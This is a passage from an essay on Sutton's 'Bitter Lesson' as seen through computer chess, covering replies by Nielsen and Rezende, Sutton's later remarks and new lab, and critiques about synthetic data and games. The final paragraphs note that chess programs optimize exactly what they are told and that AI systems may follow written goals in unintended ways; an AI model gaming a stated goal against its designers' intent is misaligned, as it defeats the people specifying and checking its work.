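In a separate reply to Sutton's essay, Nielsen calls Deep Blue a hybrid of search and expert knowledge, citing the credit it gave for rooks behind levers. He accepts that AlphaZero supports Sutton's view that general methods "ultimately" do best, but objects that "ultimately" doesn't specify when. A method that would work twenty years later was little help to an engineer who had to beat Kasparov in 1997. Nielsen guesses that Deep Blue would have trounced a program using AlphaZero's approach on 1997 computers,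 though he admits he has no evidence.

He also quotes Danilo Rezende, a DeepMind researcher, who thinks the lesson applies more where knowledge is "weak or hard to express mathematically". Physicists can state many symmetries exactly, and building them into a network can greatly reduce the data and computation it needs. Chess has exact rules, such as the rule that a bishop of the wrong colour can't force a win with a rook's pawn once the defending king reaches the corner, but it also has inexact advice, such as "Count only the important squares". If Rezende is right, positional judgement is the part of chess where learning should have the greatest advantage, and learning's success there is weaker evidence about knowledge that people can state precisely.

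### How far the lesson extends

In the interview with Patel, Sutton called the lesson "an empirical observation about a particular period in history" and said it might not apply to the next 70 years. He was unsure whether large language models are an example, since they use massive computation but learn from text that contains a great deal of human knowledge. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them, which would be another instance of the lesson.

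In July 2026 Sutton left his previous company to start Oak Lab. *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him as saying that current deep-learning methods are "weak and inefficient" and need "fundamentally new ideas". This is compatible with his essay, in which he recommends finding methods that keep improving as computation grows. He doesn't say there that any method will work if the computer is large enough. The lab aims to build a system that learns continually on about 20 watts, the power of a human brain. Brooks had used the same figure to argue against relying on more computation.

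Sutton and his co-founder, Khurram Javed, also call it "a big mistake" to train AI on synthetic data, meaning data that other programs generate. Part of their reasoning, according to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, is that the world is far more complex than any simulator. Chess doesn't have this problem, because a program can apply the rules perfectly and play as many games as its owner can afford. Stockfish's networks have done very well when trained on scores from another engine.

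Rogers (2026) criticises the comparison with games for a related reason. In her lecture slides on language models, she says that information is free in a game, whereas a language model has to represent human knowledge and so depends on it. A chess program can learn which rook placements win through more self-play, but a language model can't learn what happened in a historical event that way if nobody has supplied the facts.

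Games also have a clear goal. Sutton told Patel that prior knowledge makes sense only if it can be checked, and in chess the result of the game provides that check. An evaluation function is only a proxy for the result. Hsu warned that "Chess computers optimize precisely what their programmers tell them to optimize", which sometimes made them behave strangely.

Hsu was writing only about chess, but people who write down goals for other AI systems can run into a similar difficulty, because a system may follow the written goal in ways they didn't intend. Mistakes are easier to find in chess, though. If a bonus for levers makes a chess program play worse, programmers can find out by running enough test games, because everyone agrees who won each game. A goal such as "give good advice" has no agreed result, so people would have to decide what counts as good advice before they could test whether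 the written rule was wrong.
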